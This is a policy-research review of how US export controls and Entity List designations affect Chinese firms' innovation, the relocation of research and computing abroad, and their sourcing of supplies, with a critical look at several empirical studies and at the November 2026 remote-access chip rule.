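The large increase that Zhang and colleagues find probably comes largely from their choice of comparison firms. The designated firms were mostly in fields such as software, chips and aerospace, while the comparison group included nearly every other non-financial company on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. Even if firms can hardly predict designation, as Zhang and colleagues argue, BIS's choice need not be random. Designated firms were already younger than the others and filed many more patents, and the calculation doesn't account for patenting growing at different rates in different industries.

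The timing also gives reason to doubt that designation led to new research. Patents rose in the same year as designation, which leaves little time to start a project, invent something and write an application. Firms may have filed patents on inventions they already had, or their patenting may have been about to speed up anyway. Zhang and colleagues find no significant difference in trends before designation, but with 30 designated firms, this check can easily miss a real difference.

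Cao and colleagues compare each designated firm with others in its sector that had been patenting for a similar time and at a similar rate. Their estimate of a 9.9% fall may be slightly too small, because undesignated Chinese firms in the affected technology fields also filed fewer patents.

Some other firms patented more. Cao and colleagues trace which fields cite which, adapting a method that Han, Jiang and Mei use on US and Chinese patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies have separated. Patenting rose in fields that the affected fields cite, and fell in fields that cite the affected ones. The rise resembles the response of Chinese suppliers after 2007, but a citation shows only a link between ideas, not that one company sold anything to the other.

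Tariffs complicate all the studies that run past 2018. Li, Liu and Yuan (2025), in *The Effect of the U.S.–China Trade War on Chinese Corporate Innovation*, find that higher US tariffs were associated with higher research spending at listed Chinese manufacturers. Researchers could therefore wrongly attribute research caused by the tariffs to the Entity List. Hayakawa and Yang reduce this risk by comparing firms within the same industry and year.

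### Why ratios mislead

"Research intensity" is a firm's research spending as a share of its assets or revenue. It rises if research spending grows, but also if the firm shrinks. A firm that spends 10 million yuan on research out of revenue of 100 million has an intensity of 10%. If revenue falls by 44%, as in the study by Albertson and colleagues, and research spending stays the same, intensity rises to 18%.

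Huawei, for example, spent 131.6 billion yuan on research in 2019, or 15% of its revenue. In 2022 it spent 161.5 billion yuan, or 25%. If revenue had stayed at its 2019 level, the 2022 share would have been 19%.

The rise in Huawei's research spending doesn't show that the Entity List made the company do more research, because spending was growing faster before Huawei was listed. It grew by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018 and by about 12% a year from 2018 to 2022. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 206 billion yuan in 2022. Few companies keep growing at 19%, so that isn't a reliable counterfactual, but it shows that spending can rise after a listing even if the listing slowed its growth.

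Hayakawa and Yang suggest that earlier studies found higher research intensity (research spending divided by assets or revenue) because designated firms' assets shrank. That can explain only part of the result by Hu and colleagues. For intensity to rise by 16.58% with no extra research, assets or revenue would have to fall by 14%. Hayakawa and Yang find that assets fell by only 6% to 7%, and that intensity didn't rise. They also note that Hu and colleagues find an increase in total research spending but don't adjust for how BIS chooses firms. The missing adjustment seems a more likely reason for the disagreement than the fall in assets.

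Hayakawa and Yang estimate that in the year after designation, designated firms' research spending was about 5% lower than that of comparison firms, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 6% higher. A 50% rise, as in the 2007 study, therefore looks very unlikely over that period. The extra subsidies that the designated firms received may have supported their spending.

### The first years and the later ones

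A firm that loses a supplier may need years to hire engineers, build a laboratory and invent a substitute, so early results could miss the main benefit to research. Yu and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that affected firms filed about 11 fewer invention patents in the following year, compared with an average of 41. The shortfall was 6.5 in the second year and 3.1 in the third, when it was no longer statistically significant. Research spending fell by about 11% at first, but was about 10% higher three years later. Yu and colleagues link the early fall in patents to lower-quality imports, smaller overseas sales and less research.

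The recovery is not clear-cut, because the shortfall in the fourth year was 6.1 patents, about as large as in the second year, although the estimate is less certain. The later estimates also use about half as many observations as the first, so they cover different firms and years. The study treats 64% of its observations as affected, so it is closer to a study of exposed importers than of designated firms. Yu and colleagues examined designated firms directly, using data from 2010 to 2020, and also found fewer patents, but they had too little financial data to adjust for size or profit.

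Li, Li and Li also find that the early harm soon weakened, and that it was smaller at firms with several lines of business and ample resources. A diversified company can use profits from one product to pay for research on another, so this result fits the idea that lost income causes part of the harm.

Zhang and colleagues find the reverse pattern, in which the gain in patents appears at once, grows for two more years and then shrinks. The two patterns can't both describe the typical designated firm. Following the same firms for five or more years would help show which one does, and firms designated in 2019 and 2020 have now been on the list long enough for this.

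### Losing American colleagues

Cao and colleagues show both pressures in the same data. The fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States, while firms without American co-inventors filed more patents in total after designation. But designation had no clear effect on firms without American ties that were already patenting in a given year, so the increase may come from firms filing in years when they otherwise would not have.

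A study's result can therefore depend on which firms it includes. It would find a fall if many of its firms depended on American colleagues, but might find a rise if most were self-reliant. Cao and colleagues also find that firms with the most patents lost less. Listed companies are usually larger than average, which may be another reason studies of them find less harm.

American co-inventors had been important to China's best patents. From 2002 to 2012 they contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents granted through the US, European and international systems, but only about 6% of those granted in China. After designation, firms worked less with Americans and more with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

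The Entity List may not have caused all the broken ties. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched its "China Initiative", which pursued suspected theft of American research and made many scientists wary of working with Chinese partners. Cao and colleagues adjust for changes that affected a whole sector, but within every sector the initiative would have hit firms with American co-inventors hardest. Some research may also have continued in a sister company or another country, which this calculation would count as lost.

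### What a patent count measures

Chinese companies often file patents for reasons other than protecting an invention. For years, local governments paid them to file, and patents can help a company qualify for a lower tax rate. In 2021, Beijing ordered an end to payments for merely applying, but most of the studies cover years when such payments were common.

These payments bias a comparison only if designation changes how much a firm gains from filing. Suppose Beijing gives a designated firm a grant to replace an American sensor, and officials want proof of progress after a year. The firm can divide one modest invention into five applications, which raises its patent count by five without producing a better sensor.

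Patent counts can also understate how much research a firm does. Patent applications eventually become public, and a designated firm may not want the US government to know which American part it is trying to copy or who is helping. It could therefore file fewer applications even while doing more research.

The results also depend on which patents researchers count. China grants invention patents, design patents and "utility models", which cover smaller technical improvements and are examined much less strictly. Liu and colleagues count invention patents and utility models together. Cao and colleagues count only invention patents, and count each invention once even if the firm files it in several countries. Yu and colleagues find early harm to invention patents but not to the other two types combined, so a study that added all three together could miss it.

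To measure quality, Cao and colleagues count how often later patents cite each invention within three years and compare this with similar patents from the same year. The number of patents adjusted for citations fell by 14.0%, against 9.9% for the plain count, which suggests that the average patent became slightly less useful to others. But American companies that stop working with a designated firm may cite it less even when its inventions are just as good. Counting patents filed abroad has a similar weakness as a measure of quality, since a firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to pay for protection in their countries.

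Total research spending in yuan should count most as a measure of effort, although tax breaks give firms a reason to label other costs as research. Granted invention patents in the restricted technology, adjusted for citations, measure results better than the number of applications does. Evidence about the products would be better still, such as whether a camera maker's own image processor is as fast as the American one it used to buy.

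## Do firms move research, chip design and computing abroad because of the rules?

Chinese AI companies have rented access abroad to chips that American rules stopped them from buying. Export controls have probably also pushed some manufacturing out of China, though it is unclear how much. There is much less evidence on whether research and chip design have moved. When a designated firm files fewer patents, it may be doing less research, or a sister company or foreign laboratory may have taken over the work, and most patent studies can't show which of these happened.

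Routing means moving research, computing or purchasing to another firm or country so that a rule no longer applies. It can be legal or illegal.

### One office, three explanations

A hypothetical Chinese chip designer opens an office in Singapore and hires 80 engineers. It may be responding to the controls legally, for instance by working with suppliers that can lawfully serve the office but not headquarters. It may instead have wanted to get a tax break, be near customers, or avoid American tariffs on goods from China. Or it may be evading the controls by using the office to pass items that need a licence to headquarters without one.

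Company registers, patents and job advertisements could look much the same in all three cases. A comparison group helps separate the commercial reasons from the other two. If 40 of 100 designated firms open foreign offices and 30 of 100 similar undesignated firms do, the controls account for about 10 of the offices. But the comparison doesn't show which 10, or whether any of them broke the law, which depends on what each office obtained, who used it and what the rules said at the time.

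Each kind of record can also mislead in its own way.

**Inventors' addresses.** Patents usually list where each inventor lives, so a growing number of inventors in a place such as Singapore can suggest that research has moved there. But Chinese multinationals were inventing abroad long before the controls, so a foreign address is weak evidence of a response to them unless the company listed fewer such addresses before. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026), a review of research on how multinationals create and spread knowledge, reports that from 1980 to 2014, 67% of Chinese multinationals' patented inventions came entirely from inventors at foreign affiliates. Less than 1% came entirely from headquarters, compared with 61% for American multinationals and 89% for Japanese ones. The Chinese figures don't show that most Chinese research took place abroad, because they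 cover only 1,133 inventions, each patented in America, Europe and Japan, and companies with foreign laboratories are more likely to seek such patents.

A company register shows when a foreign subsidiary was set up and often who owns it, but not whether anyone works there. The subsidiary may be a sales office or exist only for tax reasons. Its staff numbers and research spending are better evidence of whether the firm has moved research abroad.

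Official Chinese figures on investment abroad often record the first place the money goes, such as Hong Kong, rather than the country where the factory or laboratory ends up. Databases of announced projects usually give the final location, but they include some projects that companies never build.

**Job advertisements** describe the work, so researchers can use them to tell whether a company is hiring chip designers or salespeople. But 50 advertisements in Singapore may be for 50 new jobs, or for five jobs that the company keeps failing to fill. If the company is hiring just as fast in Shenzhen, it is expanding rather than moving.

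A data-centre lease shows how much capacity a tenant may use, but not what the tenant uses it for. A Chinese company with a popular video app in Indonesia would need servers near its users even without export controls. The tenant may also be a cloud company that rents the machines to others.

### What moves easily

Alfaro and colleagues divide a company's knowledge into three types. Codified knowledge is in designs, software and machines, which can cross borders easily, but governments can also identify and restrict them. Tacit knowledge is what engineers have learned from experience, and it spreads mainly when people work together. Organisational knowledge is in a company's routines and relationships with suppliers, and others can usually get it only by buying or partnering with the company.

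Chip design should be easier to move abroad than chip manufacturing, since a design team mostly needs engineers and software, while a factory needs hundreds of machines and suppliers. But Alfaro and colleagues cite evidence that passing knowledge between headquarters and foreign affiliates is expensive, which is one reason companies keep their most knowledge-intensive work at home.

A foreign laboratory can also bring knowledge back. One study found that growth in American research during the 1990s made British manufacturers at least 5% more productive by 2000. Most of the benefit went to companies that already had a large share of their inventors in the United States. If Chinese companies gain from foreign laboratories in the same way, a control that pushes research abroad could give them access to more foreign expertise. But it could also slow them down by separating researchers from the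 factories where they test their ideas.

### Research that moves to a sister company

Research can escape an end-user control without leaving China by moving to another company in the same business group that BIS has not designated. He and Lyu use the Entity List to study this possibility in *Export Controls and Innovation Transfer within Chinese Business Groups* (2025), which concerns research rather than production. In their working paper *How Export Controls Reshape China's Outward FDI*, Liu and Lu (2026) cite that study as evidence that innovation rose at firms that were affected only indirectly.

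When a sister company innovates more, the increase may not all be work transferred from the designated firm. Suppose a designated firm's patent applications fall from 100 a year to 80, while its sister company's rise from 20 to 45. In similar groups with no designated member, the designated firm's counterpart stays at 100 and the sister's counterpart rises from 20 to 30. Compared with those groups, the designated firm has lost 20 applications a year, its sister has gained 15, and the group as a whole has lost 5. A study of the designated firm alone would find a loss of 20, four times the group's loss. A study that used the sister as the comparison firm would report a loss of 45, because it would add the sister's whole increase of 25 to the designated firm's loss of 20.

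The inventors' names would help to explain why the sister company files more patent applications. If the extra applications come from engineers who used to invent for the designated firm, either the engineers have moved to the sister company or the group is just filing their inventions under its name. If they come from new engineers, the sister company has expanded, perhaps with a government grant.

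Studies of whole corporate groups avoid double counting, but they don't detect research moving within a group. For example, Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending, which is consistent with a group either moving research between its listed companies or doing nothing.

The suspended Affiliates Rule would discourage only some of these transfers, because it would not apply to a sister company if BIS has not listed its parent.

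### Chinese investment abroad

Liu and Lu's paper, from the Asia Competitiveness Institute at the National University of Singapore, has the broadest evidence on relocation. They use Global Trade Alert, a database of trade restrictions, to find the year in which each industry first faced a barrier on exports to China. They then count Chinese investment projects abroad each year by industry and destination, such as electronic components in Vietnam. They use the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator to compare industries that faced a barrier with those that never did.

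| Destination | Outcome | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | Value of investment, where there was any | +121% | +32% to +268% |
| All countries | Chance of any investment, 6.6% before | −0.5 points | −1.5 to +0.5 |
| "Connector" economies | Chance of any investment, 4.9% before | +3.1 points | +0.6 to +5.6 |
| ASEAN countries | Chance of any investment, 4.1% before | +3.2 points | +1.4 to +5.0 |

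The connector economies are Vietnam, Poland, Mexico, Morocco and Indonesia, which many economists believe have gained from tensions between the United States and China. ASEAN is a group of Southeast Asian countries that includes Vietnam and Indonesia. The paper's headline that investment became 60% to 80% more likely is based on the increases of about 3 percentage points, or roughly 30 more cases per 1,000 combinations of country and industry.

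The paper's other main finding, that the value of investment more than doubled, applies only to places and industries where Chinese firms invested both before and after the barrier, which is 229 of the 2,654 affected combinations. Suppose Chinese companies invest $100 million in electronics in each of two countries. After a control, they stop investing in one and put $200 million into the other. Total investment hasn't changed, but a study of only the second country would find that investment doubled. When Liu and Lu include the combinations with no investment, the estimated increase is about 3% and only weakly significant. That estimate is also hard to interpret because it depends on the currency unit they add before taking logs.

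The results for Southeast Asia are more persuasive, but American tariffs could explain part of them. All the estimates of the chance of investment use the same 2,758 comparison combinations, drawn from every destination. If Chinese companies were investing more in every Vietnamese industry to avoid tariffs, investment in the affected industries there would outpace investment in unaffected industries worldwide, even if export controls had no effect. Investment trends in the two groups weren't clearly different before the controls, but that doesn't rule out tariffs, because they began in the same years as many of the controls. Comparing affected and unaffected industries within Vietnam would be fairer.

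The chance of investment also didn't rise for all countries combined, so it must have fallen outside ASEAN, very roughly by 1.4 points. That looks more like companies choosing Southeast Asia over other destinations than a general move out of China.

Liu and Lu also address the possibility that Chinese industrial policy both pushed strategic companies abroad and attracted foreign controls. They compare strategic industries only with one another, using the different dates on which controls reached them, and still find more investment abroad.

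The researchers used the host countries' trade to test whether the projects involved real production. In industries that received Chinese investment, an index of imports from China, weighted toward important production inputs, rose by about 76% after the controls. Exports to the United States did not rise, although they would have if companies were mainly finishing Chinese goods abroad to avoid American tariffs. Imports from China rose much less in host-country industries that faced the same controls but had no Chinese investment. This is reasonable evidence of new factories, though the first comparison includes only 26 unaffected combinations. The trade test is less useful for detecting evasion of export controls, because restricted goods would go to China rather than America.

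The study measures production and trade, not research. Some of the projects may be laboratories, but the results don't separate them from factories. The trade database covers barriers imposed by any country, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of American controls.

### Japanese factories leaving China

Foreign companies may leave China for the same reasons that Chinese ones expand abroad. In *US export controls and the restructuring of global value chains*, Fukao and Deseatnicov study Japanese companies' manufacturing affiliates from 2010 to 2021. They use 61 official American notices to count how often the United States tightened or relaxed its controls on each product. They then combine these counts with data on the inputs each industry uses to estimate how much the controls raised that industry's production costs.

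They then test whether affiliates were more likely to close or otherwise leave when this index was higher, and whether this relationship differed in China. They adjust for wages, the cost of capital, productivity and the affiliate's size. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between industries or years, made an affiliate up to 2.52 percentage points more likely to leave, or up to 25 additional exits per 1,000 affiliates. The effect was strongest in telecoms and electronics.

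Chinese manufacturers also became much stronger competitors in those industries. Fukao and Deseatnicov note that competition and the pandemic probably contributed to the exits too. Japanese affiliates had been leaving China at a higher rate than they left other regions since the mid-2010s, before the United States tightened the controls in 2018. The adjustment for productivity should capture some of the effect of competition, but perhaps not that of a price war or a government campaign to buy Chinese products. Another weakness is that counting notices gives minor and major rule changes equal weight.

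A company's exit from China also doesn't show where its production went. A Japanese company may open a factory in Thailand, bring the work home, or sell its Chinese factory to a local partner. In the last case, the production stays in China and a Chinese company may gain technology. This study measures only production. Its data end before the October 2022 chip controls, so it can't show whether those controls caused more companies to leave.

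### Computing that moves without its engineers

A Chinese AI company can move its computing abroad without leaving any of these traces. Its engineers can stay in Beijing and connect to chips in Malaysia that someone else owns, so no inventor changes address and no Chinese money goes into a factory.

Chinese companies couldn't freely buy advanced chips for foreign data centres, but until November 2026 it was generally legal for them to rent time on chips that another company owned. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The chairman of the House committee on China nevertheless called such arrangements "dangerous export control loopholes" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes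 Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In the new rule, BIS also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge, so researchers can't always say which past rentals were lawful.

The American controls give Chinese companies a reason to use chips abroad, but so do China's own import restrictions, cheap electricity and foreign users. No study has yet estimated how much less computing Chinese companies would have rented abroad without the controls.

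### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered, even if all its engineers live in Singapore. Officials decide applications case by case.

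The rule applies when the computing exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's October 2023 chip rule calculates a chip's TPP like this:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so about 758 H200s would reach the threshold. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can fall under the controls, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and 2,500 such chips would reach the threshold.

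TPP measures peak speed rather than total work, so a smaller group of chips can do the same work over a longer time. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. At the same peak speed per chip, 757 H200s would take about five months. That is manageable for a model of V3's size, but the most advanced models now need far more computing. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies to the combined computing of data centres that operate as a single system.

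The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing videos or products for users. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Those that begin serving Chinese customers on that scale later also need one.

A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries unless the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Suppliers must report shipments to those exempt customers.

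The rule also makes it harder for chip designers to use foreign factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the factories have specific grounds to conclude otherwise. The November rule removes some of those grounds for designers without approved or authorised status, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. A Chinese designer therefore gains less by moving to Singapore. BIS says this gives it oversight of companies that want to use advanced factories in third countries, but doesn't say how many have moved for that purpose.

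The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This suggests that the rule matters to cloud companies, but the figure covers only about the first two weeks and combines business that may resume once a licence arrives with business that is permanently lost. It also doesn't show how much computing Chinese companies have lost, since some may have found it elsewhere. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them in foreign data centres.

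### A study that could show whether the rule changes behaviour

A good study would follow how much advanced computing Chinese companies use, both abroad and in China, from at least a year before the rule to two years after it. It would start with American-owned data centres in Malaysia. The five-country licence requirement doesn't apply to American companies, but the restriction on Chinese customers does, so researchers could study the effect of the customer restriction alone.

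The main comparison group would be customers without Chinese parent companies who rent the same chips from the same operators, and so face the same prices, electricity shortages and delays. A second comparison would use the affected Chinese companies' own work on recommender systems, which is exempt from the rules. The companies' finances and expectations about Beijing's policies would be the same for both kinds of work, but a company might describe other work as a recommender system.

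Suppose the Chinese companies' foreign rentals fall from the equivalent of 100,000 H200s to 60,000 over a year, while the comparison customers' rentals grow by 30%. At that growth rate, the Chinese companies would have rented 130,000, so the rule reduced their foreign rentals by 70,000, or 54%. If their computing inside China also grew by 45,000 more than expected, their net loss is 25,000.

The estimates should allow for comparison customers, who may rent the machines that Chinese companies give up. If the comparison customers' rentals would otherwise have grown by 20%, the reduction in foreign rentals is 60,000 and the total loss is 15,000. Data centres with no Chinese customers would make a useful further comparison, although lower rental prices could affect them too.

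The possible effects of the rule should produce different patterns:

| What the rule does | Chinese companies' large foreign rentals | Their computing in China | Other foreign rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follow the comparison group | No unusual change | No unusual change |
| Cuts their total computing | Fall | No unusual change | Others take up some spare capacity |
| Moves work back to China | Fall | Rises by a similar amount | Others take up some spare capacity |
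| Leads them to rent less at a time | Fall | No unusual change | Chinese rentals cluster just below the threshold |
| Moves work to companies the rule doesn't cover | Fall | No unusual change | New customers grow unusually fast |

Several of these could happen together. Licensing records are also necessary, because if BIS approved every application, rentals might continue as if the rule didn't exist. In the last row, usage figures alone couldn't show whether a company had really moved its headquarters or was hiding its owner. Investigators would need ownership records and evidence of who used the results.

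The starting date is hard to choose. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was coming, so some companies may have rented more in advance and others may have held back. Existing services can continue without a licence until 17 February 2027, so the first full quarter under the rule begins in April. BIS also made H200s easier to license for China in January 2026, which could have reduced demand for foreign rentals before the November rule had any effect. The Affiliates Rule may return on 10 January 2027, so researchers should look separately at companies owned by designated firms.

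A few very large customers may account for most of the rentals, so one company's decision could change the result. Researchers should repeat the calculation, leaving out each large customer in turn. They could also test for clustering below thresholds that the rules don't use, such as 9 million TPP. If rentals cluster there as well, the clustering may occur because operators sell computing in standard sizes.

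The operators have the best data, and they must now check whether their customers have Chinese owners. Those checks could make Chinese companies appear to rent more after the rule, because operators had not identified all of them before. Researchers would need to trace the owners of earlier customers in the same way and leave out customers whose ownership they can't establish for both periods.

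## Where do restricted firms get their supplies afterwards?

Chinese firms that lose American suppliers mostly seem to turn to Chinese ones. They probably also buy more from their existing suppliers in Europe and in Asian countries allied with the United States. Some restricted chips also reach China illegally, but estimates of how many differ by a factor of ten or more. There is much better evidence on who supplies restricted firms than on what those firms receive or how much they pay.

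### Chinese suppliers replace American ones

The main evidence comes from the New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues. They use FactSet's records of links between companies to compare Chinese firms on BIS's Entity List, Military End User List or Unverified List with firms on none of these lists. Both groups had bought from American suppliers. The researchers use the same stacked design and three-year window as in their work on American suppliers.

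| Outcome for restricted Chinese firms | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Links with American suppliers that end | +70% | −5% to +206% |
| New links with Chinese suppliers | +49% | +3% to +116% |
| New links with American suppliers | −23% | −46% to +12% |
| Total number of suppliers | 0% | −19% to +24% |
| Chinese suppliers' share of the total | +34% | +9% to +66% |
| American suppliers' share of the total | −25% | −41% to −4% |

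The percentages are calculated from the study's coefficients, and the margins of error from its standard errors. For a firm with the average mix of suppliers, the Chinese share would rise from 43% to about 58%, and the American share would fall from 35% to about 26%.

Crosignani and colleagues conclude that restricted firms quickly replace the American suppliers they lose, because their total number of suppliers doesn't change significantly. But the margin of error allows for a loss of almost a fifth of all suppliers or a gain of almost a quarter. The averages also suggest that restricted firms gain Chinese suppliers faster than they lose American ones. Very roughly, a firm loses one extra American supplier every three years and gains one extra Chinese supplier every year. Three new suppliers on top of 15 would be a 20% rise, which could easily go undetected in this study. A firm may need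 several small Chinese suppliers to do the job of one large American company.

The comparison is also weaker than the one for American suppliers, because the economists adjust for the year and each Chinese firm's number of customers, but not for its industry. Restricted firms are mostly in telecoms, transport and electronic equipment. If the Chinese government was already pushing such companies to buy Chinese parts, the estimated effect of the American lists would include some of that switch. The two groups followed similar trends in the three years before the restrictions, which is somewhat reassuring. But with only 211 observations of restricted firms, a moderate difference in trends would be hard to see.

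The three lists also differ in severity. Of the 732 Chinese organisations the economists counted, 253 were on the Unverified List, whose members can still buy many American goods. If the firms in the supplier data have a similar mix, the averages probably understate how much a typical Entity List designation affects a firm's American suppliers.

Firms that BIS never named lose American suppliers too. When BIS restricts one of an American company's Chinese customers, the company ends 50% to 75% more links with its other Chinese customers and forms fewer new ones. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the economists' summary of their own study, reports a 60% to 68% fall in new links. This looks like an error in converting the coefficients to percentages. The coefficients in the 2025 version are −0.52 and −0.47, which convert to falls of 41% and 38%, while leaving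 out the minus signs gives 69% and 60%. Even the smaller falls mean that a Chinese company has a noticeably harder time finding a new American supplier because BIS restricted another firm.

### Counting suppliers doesn't show what they supply

Suppose a hypothetical camera maker with 15 suppliers loses the American company that made its image processor and replaces it with a Chinese one. The new processor is slower, costs 20% more and arrives in half the quantity. The camera maker still has 15 suppliers, and a larger share of them are Chinese, but both figures would be the same if the new processor were better and cheaper.

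FactSet's records can also change when the trade doesn't. An American company with a licence to supply a designated firm may stop mentioning that customer on its website, so the link seems to have ended. A Chinese chipmaker may advertise a small trial order because investors like companies that replace American parts. Both would make the switch to Chinese suppliers look larger than it was.

A count of suppliers can miss a large increase in what a firm buys from an existing supplier. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. For some years the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking technology to Chinese firms while the Netherlands still allowed ASML to sell them most of its machines. Crosignani and colleagues report that restricted Chinese firms bought more from ASML in that period. A chipmaker that had always bought from ASML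 would still be counted as having one Dutch lithography supplier, even if its orders rose from two machines a year to twenty.

The count also leaves out quality. The Dutch government never let ASML ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore keep ASML as a supplier and buy more from it than before, but still be unable to get these machines.

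The Dutch government began restricting some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in 2023 and widened the restrictions in 2024. Chipmakers can use a lithography machine for many years, so a firm that bought one before the restrictions would still be producing chips with it long after FactSet recorded the end of the relationship. The firm would then be most vulnerable to losing access to spare parts and repairs, which a supplier count doesn't cover separately either.

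### Foreign suppliers that sell more

The economists use the revenue of companies outside the United States to test whether restricted firms buy more from them. Their data cover 6,372 suppliers of Chinese firms, 600 of which supply a restricted firm. They compare the 600 with suppliers of unrestricted Chinese firms in the same industry and of similar size.

Suppliers in allied places (the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Canada) had about 14% more revenue than expected after BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers (margin of error 3% to 26%). Across all countries outside the United States, the gain was only about 3%, which could be chance. The economists think allied companies gain more because their products are closer substitutes for American ones, which makes sense for chips and machine tools.

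A 14% rise in total revenue is a lot to attribute to a few customers, though. If a Japanese supplier made 10% of its sales to restricted Chinese firms, those firms would have to buy 2.4 times as much to raise its total sales by 14%. Some may have bought that much while building up stocks, but the suppliers were probably growing for other reasons too. The study uses broad industry groups, one of which includes both chips and household appliances. In a worldwide chip boom, a Taiwanese chipmaker's revenue would grow faster than a washing machine maker's, and part of the difference would be counted as Chinese demand redirected by the controls.

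There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the economists treat every foreign supplier as free to sell. The foreign direct product rule stopped some of them, such as the Taiwanese factories that had made Huawei's chips. Including them makes the average gain smaller than it would be for suppliers that could sell without a licence.

The foreign suppliers' profit as a share of assets didn't change significantly, which is weak evidence that they didn't charge their Chinese customers far more. If those customers made up a tenth of a supplier's sales, a 30% price rise would add only 3% to its revenue, and the study could miss the resulting change in profit.

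### What customs records can and can't show

Two studies used customs records, which track goods rather than relationships, to check whether controlled products still arrive. Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) and Deseatnicov and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in trade in goods subject to American controls. Fukao and Deseatnicov, who report these results, suggest that even the most detailed product codes, nine digits in Japan and ten in America, are too broad for a fall to show up.

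Some arithmetic shows how much this matters:

change in category = controlled share × change in controlled goods + uncontrolled share × change in the rest

Suppose American companies sell China $1 billion a year of goods under one trade code, of which $50 million needs a licence. A control cuts sales of the licensed goods by 80%, or $40 million. If nothing else changes, total sales under the code fall by 4%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad year. If sales of the uncontrolled goods grow by 10%, the total rises by 5.5%, even though the control stopped most of the sales it targeted.

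AI chips are hard to track by customs code. The international code for processors doesn't separate fast chips from slow ones, so it covers washing machine controllers as well as AI chips. Once an AI chip is inside a server, customs officers count it as part of a computer, so a researcher who follows only the chip code would miss it.

Average import prices can help show whether the most expensive chips have stopped arriving. If China imports 100 million processors for $2 billion one year and 105 million for $1.6 billion the next, the average price has fallen from $20 to about $15. The most expensive chips may have disappeared from the shipments, but a general fall in prices would have the same effect. Comparing average prices under the same customs code in shipments to a country without controls would separate the two explanations.

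Broad codes may not fully explain why there was no statistically significant fall. Officials may have approved licences, exporters may have switched to products just below the limits, or the controls may have blocked very little. The result is consistent with all of these. Liu and colleagues did find a sharp fall after the 2007 rule, but they had records for each importing company.

Trade figures are also hard to interpret because Chinese customs normally records the country where goods were made. An Nvidia chip made and packaged in Taiwan counts as an import from Taiwan and may never appear in American export figures. American chip exports to China could therefore stay the same even if the controls stopped every shipment of Nvidia's best products.

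Gaps between two countries' trade records can point to disguised shipments, because every shipment should appear once as an export and once as an import. Suppose Malaysia reports selling China $100 million of servers and China reports buying $130 million from Malaysia. The extra $30 million might be servers that sellers described as something else when they left Malaysia. The gap could also arise because importers often include freight and insurance in the value and exporters usually don't. A ship that leaves in December may also arrive in January, and the two customs offices may put the same machine under different codes.

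Most of those causes exist with or without a control, so a fairer test is whether the gap grows after a control begins, and whether it grows more for controlled categories than for similar uncontrolled ones. Even that test misses smugglers who make the same false declaration to both customs offices, or who carry chips across the border without declaring them.

**Trade through third countries.** Researchers can also look for countries that suddenly import more of a restricted product and sell more of it to China. If Thailand's imports of servers rise by $500 million and its exports of servers to China rise by $400 million, the same servers may be passing through. But Thailand could also be filling new data centres with imported Nvidia servers while its factories export ordinary office servers. Shipment records with model numbers would show which is happening, but public trade statistics don't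 include that detail.

Chip companies' sales figures can also be misleading. A company in Singapore may pay for servers that go straight to a data centre in another country, so high reported sales to Singapore don't mean that the chips went there.

### Buying through a company that BIS hasn't named

A designated firm may not need a foreign route if a related company can order the goods. Under the "legally distinct" test that BIS used before September 2025, restrictions on a designated firm also covered its branches, even those trading under a different name, but not its separate subsidiaries.

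The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains why the agency became dissatisfied with this test. Designated firms could keep creating new companies to obtain American goods, and the agency had to find and designate each one, which frequently required further rules.

This kind of purchase also makes the supplier data harder to interpret. If an American company stops selling to a designated firm and starts selling to that firm's subsidiary, FactSet records the end of one link and the start of another. Crosignani and colleagues' method would count the ended link as a loss for the designated firm, although the business group may be getting the same goods.

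The Affiliates Rule would require a licence for most such purchases. Its 50% ownership threshold includes indirect stakes and combines the holdings of different designated firms, so a company 30% owned by one and 25% by another would be covered. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. The Treasury has long used the same threshold for its financial sanctions, and BIS asked the public whether its own should be lower.

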